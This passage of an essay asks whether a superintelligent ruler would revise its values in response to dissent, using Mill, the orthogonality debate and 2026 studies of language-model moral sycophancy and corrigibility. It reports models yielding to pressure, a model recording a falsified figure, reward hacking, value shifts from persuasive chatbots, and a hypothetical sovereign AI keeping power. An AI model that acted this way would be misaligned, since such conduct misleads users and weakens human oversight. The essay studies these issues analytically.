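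Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press and elected councils but keeps the final say. Public opinion will then form, and sooner or later most people will oppose something he does. If he defers to them, he becomes a constitutional king. If he does not, he must either crush the opposition or live with a permanent quarrel. Mill thought such a quarrel could have "but one possible ending": the monarch would have to give way or be replaced by someone who would.

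This last step assumes that the people can win. A sovereign superintelligence could let them criticise it for centuries and carry on as before. The other half of the dilemma also has a gap, because Mill treats changing course as obeying the majority. A ruler can also change course because it finds an objection sound, and it keeps its authority when it does, as a teacher does when correcting a sum after a pupil spots the mistake. Past dissenters often needed rulers to judge their objections this way. Few free people on Barbados in 1675 agreed with William Edmundson that perpetual slavery was unlawful, so a governor who obeyed free opinion would have ignored him.

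Mill's argument about the freedom of such subjects is stronger. However much freedom the despot allowed them, they would know that he could take it back at any moment, and Mill called them "legally slaves" of an indulgent master. People in that position may be careful about what they say, even to a ruler that wants to hear it.

### Whose opinion would it hear?

Mill assumed that people would form their own opinions if a despot let them talk, but a ruler that talked to everyone every day might mostly hear its own views repeated.

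*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short, natural conversations with a chatbot built to persuade shifted people's moral values in the intended direction, and that the shift lasted. A ruler could use such conversations deliberately to rid itself of critics. It could also shift people's values by accident, while answering their moral questions as well as it could.

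Researchers use the term "value lock-in" for values becoming so entrenched that people can no longer change them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Language models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users, who absorb them and write them down again for the next models to learn. Everyone becomes more confident, although nobody has added any evidence. The paper demonstrates this process in simulations with language models, measuring lock-in by the loss of diversity in beliefs. Real people also encounter new ideas through travel, arguments and children who disagree with them, and the paper leaves open how far such exploration would counteract the loop.

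Lock-in may even come from serving people well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that earns a user's trust by closely fitting their present values. The user then relies on it more, and its growing influence holds the user to the preferences the assistant learned at the start. The researchers call this a "trust trap". They point out that people control an AI only if they can both override it and notice when they should, and the trap makes them less able to notice. An assistant that had learned Beatrice Potter's opinions in 1889 might have kept finding her good arguments against votes for women, and she might never have publicly changed her mind in 1906.

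### Why a good objection might not move it

Even if the subjects keep their own opinions and the ruler understands their objections perfectly, it may have no reason to act on them. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final values. A brilliant ruler with the wrong final values could therefore be impossible to persuade.

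*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that people who use the orthogonality thesis to predict disaster give "intelligence" two meanings. When they warn that an AI could escape human control, they mean general intelligence like a human's, but greater. The thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. A chess program has some of that skill but doesn't consider whether chess is worth playing. Humans do consider whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes change them on moral grounds and act accordingly, as John Newton did when he turned against the slave trade he had once worked in. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a generally superintelligent agent could not do the same, though they accept that a badly designed instrumental AI could do great damage.

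Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that such an AI probably could revise its goals but might not want to. A ruler whose only final value is a large sugar harvest, for example, might write the best essay anyone has ever read on why slavery is wrong. But it would also see that caring about slaves would reduce the harvest, which by its present values is a reason not to start caring. In a shorter summary of his argument, Dung gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win and would be foolish to let himself start wanting something else, because he might then join the other side.

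Humans do change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why an AI would be different. He suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to square with the suffragette Marion Wallace-Dunlop's refusal of food in prison. His better explanation is that developers usually train AI systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward its trainers have defined, and that this can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward, however silly. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a system could learn the very broad abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward.

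Dung also answers the argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally because there are objective moral truths, it could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is motivated not to do it. In a 2020 survey, 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such truths, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards some form of the view that moral judgment motivates action. Dung replies that this second view is about when a statement counts as a sincere moral judgment. An AI could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone without disproving the view, because a philosopher who held it would conclude that the AI had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

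The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts the orthogonality thesis for a more practical reason. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post, quotes his remark that anyone who really accepts the thesis in practice cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". Dung also mentions Aaronson's evidence, that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany and Austria were Jews whom the regime had driven from their posts, so they did not need unusual insight to see what was wrong with it. Leading biologists had also supported eugenics. Education may well improve people who already care about others, by showing them what that concern requires, but it would not improve a mind without any such concern in this way.

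Dung's argument allows for a ruler that listens, if its final values are of the right kind. A ruler that cares only about a fixed list of outcomes has no reason to change when someone objects to the list. But a ruler whose final value is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would want to hear good objections. It would also protect its openness to them, for the same reason that the sugar-lover would protect its love of sugar.

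### Do language models revise moral judgments for good reasons?

Today's language models are the only AI systems on which researchers can test moral openness, and several groups did so in 2026. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to answer 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions, adding a claim, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Sometimes this was the answer that the benchmark, a standard set of test questions, counted as right, and sometimes it was the other. A model that could tell good corrections from bad ones would follow the helpful claims more often than the misleading ones.

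| Questions and instructions | Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, with a request to reason first | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral, with an instruction to judge independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |

On factual questions the models were somewhat selective about which pressure they followed, but on moral questions they followed good and bad pressure equally often. Asking them to reason first made them give way more. Kim and Flanigan read a sample of the reasoning from cases where a model had abandoned a right moral answer, and in about four in five the pressure had become part of the reasoning.

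The moral result has a serious weakness. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3 percent of the moral questions right, about what they would score by guessing. If their first answers had nothing to do with the benchmark's labels, they would yield to "helpful" and "misleading" pressure at equal rates anyway. Kim and Flanigan checked questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed, and the models still gave way to misleading pressure more on moral questions than on factual ones. This check deals with unclear questions, but not with the possibility that the models' moral judgments differ from the benchmark's labels. The experiment is better evidence that the models yield to insistence than that they cannot recognise a good moral correction.

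*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models that judge pictures as well as text. When a user disputed a moral judgment without new evidence, open models gave in 33.5 to 42.9 percent of the time on average, and proprietary models 7.3 to 16.4 percent. The models switched from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right. Those that were better at correcting their mistakes also introduced more new ones, so it was hard to make a model both steady and correctable.

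Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models arguments to consider, which neither of those experiments did. They asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed each model its earlier answer along with a persuasive case for a different point on the scale. When the case was for a position one or two points away, the models moved 30 to 50 percent of the distance. When it was for a position at least four points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent. The quality of the arguments, as rated by another AI model, explained little of this difference.

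A ruler that gave less weight to views further from its own might have been persuaded by abolitionists who asked for kinder treatment of slaves, but much less by Elizabeth Heyrick, who demanded their immediate freedom. Wang and Koch warn that discounting distant views keeps a model stable but may shut out legitimate correction.

The source of an opinion also mattered. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, adopted a position it had not favoured 91 percent of the time when Wang and Koch told it that the position was its own earlier answer, 44 percent when they attributed the position to the user, and 17 percent when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models were much harder to fool. When three other AI agents all argued against them, more capable models gave up their first answer in 41.5 percent of cases, compared with 91.5 percent for two less capable models. A ruler that resisted pressure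 in this way would be harder to bully but might also be harder to correct. The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether any of these changes of answer was an improvement.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested at Google DeepMind whether rewarding a small model for arguing well would make it judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model write groups of eight arguments about each, applying a different ethical theory each time. The model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. Its preferences broadly matched those of human judges.

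The model became more decisive. On difficult dilemmas, it changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the options, down from 14.3 percent. But when they presented the same dispute from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0 percent, compared with 45.3). It also chose the correct moral of a fable slightly less often, 53.4 percent of the time instead of 56.5. The proposal to have AIs grade one another's philosophy could likewise make them more decisive without improving their judgment, although a model this small is a poor stand-in for the graders the proposal's supporters have in mind.

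A model can also reach a sound judgment and not act on it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with 248 invented scenarios. In one, a hospital worker can secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own, by recording a false waiting time. OLMo-3, a small open model, chose the honest figure when asked what she should do. When told that it was the worker, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. It took the action it had called wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than in versions without the temptation. The procedure may explain part of the gap between judgment and action, since the model could reason before judging but had to act at once. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, it followed its own judgment more often.

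Whether the gap appears seems to depend on training. The test detected it in Meta's version of Llama 3.1 but not in Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same underlying model. This fits Dung's view that developers can shape what a system does separately from what it can work out.

Reasoning first also had a less welcome effect, moving OLMo-3 towards following a written rule even in a separate set of cases where doing so would harm someone who was absent. An official who reasoned this way would have returned runaway slaves to their owners, as American law required.

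*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared quick and reflective answers from five leading families of models. Thinking first changed between 1 and 9 percent of the verdicts. More often, the model kept its verdict but justified it with a different ethical theory. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models identify and weigh the moral considerations in a case as well as human experts or better. This is consistent with the failures above, since a person can also weigh a case well alone and then give way when someone confident disagrees.

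This is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Most of the models were small or came out in 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones were less easily swayed by pressure. A superintelligence might easily tell an argument from mere insistence. The difference between the two versions of Llama 3.1 is the finding most likely to apply to one, because it depended on how developers trained the model and not on its capability.

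### Models that have read only old books

A more revealing test would use a mind that had learned its morals from a society in error. Several groups have built something like one by training models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares a model whose training text ends in 1913 with others whose text ends between 1875 and 1930. It measures how well each predicts text from before and after its cutoff date, which tests historical knowledge, not moral openness.

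*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers collected verdicts on 12 moral questions from a model trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English from before 1930, then asked people to predict them. Because the researchers chose the verdicts beforehand, the task shows how well people today understand an older outlook, but it cannot show whether the model would give that outlook up.

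A direct test would be to give such a model the dissenters' arguments and see which ones change its verdict. A model trained on text up to 1913, the year of Almroth Wright's book, could be given the cotton workers' case for the vote, though it might already have read that case, along with Mill's speech and the replies to it. These models come too late to test the arguments against slavery, since Britain and the United States had both abolished it by 1875. They are also small by today's standards, so a model that rejected a good argument might have failed to understand it.

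### Designing a ruler that would listen

If intelligence does not guarantee openness, a ruler's designers would have to build openness into it. AI researchers call a related aim corrigibility. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* defines it as making a system humble enough to listen to people's corrections "even though it doesn't have to".

Subjects can object only to what they notice, which may be very little if the ruler is far more capable than they are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by imagining humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one version, the humans take satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants cannot grasp what a farm is. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its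 nest but cannot use an antifungal, and the colonies die. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood, and its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that any version is completely satisfactory.

Even an ant can resist being eaten, however, and people under such a ruler could report that something hurt them without understanding why. But they would not report the ruler's failure to help if they didn't know help was possible, just as ants dying of fungus don't know that anyone could have saved them.

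In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, the AI company Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and allows it to reach unconventional conclusions. It also asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour and not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. This makes sense for a system that people can overrule, because they can act on a good argument when Claude gives them one. An AI that followed this default in 1750 would have gone along with slavery, even if it had concluded that slavery was wrong. If that AI had been sovereign, nobody else could have acted on its conclusion.

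Another proposal is to make a ruler's decisions, and its rule, reversible. Mill allowed one exception to his case against despots, for emergencies in which someone takes absolute power for a limited time to remove obstacles to freedom. His examples were Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene, and ancient writers report that Pittacus gave up power after ten years. An AI could likewise govern for a fixed term, or make laws that lapse unless people renew them. But a sovereign AI would leave on time only if its own values led it to. Some of its effects would also outlast its term. If brief conversations with a chatbot can have lasting effects on people's moral values, ten years of them might lead people to vote to keep the ruler.

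A ruler could also protect dissent, for example by letting people object anonymously, keeping AI out of some of the places where they meet, and answering every serious objection in public. But people with a right to be heard can still face long delays, as Chester's Quakers did. A superintelligence could write a plausible answer to any objection, even a correct one, and its subjects might be unable to find the flaw in the answer.

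The remaining option is to divide power among several AIs, or between AIs and people, so that no single AI is sovereign. Someone ignored by one authority could then turn to another and apply the kind of pressure that past reforms often needed. However, Palladium describes a common fear that advanced AIs could cooperate so precisely that they would in effect become one agent. Separate powers can also block good changes, as in 1730, when the Chesterfield Quakers held up a stricter rule on buying slaves.

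Palladium argues that a world ruler would become divided even if nobody designed it that way, because it would need specialised parts, which would develop their own interests and turn on one another without an outside enemy. The argument relies on comparisons with human minds and governments, and on mathematical theorems about what a formal system can prove about itself. Those theorems may rule out some guarantees of stability, but they do not predict a collapse. Rival factions inside a ruler also need not care about the people below them, though their quarrels can sometimes help those people, as the American dispute did when it got Britain's elite talking about slavery.
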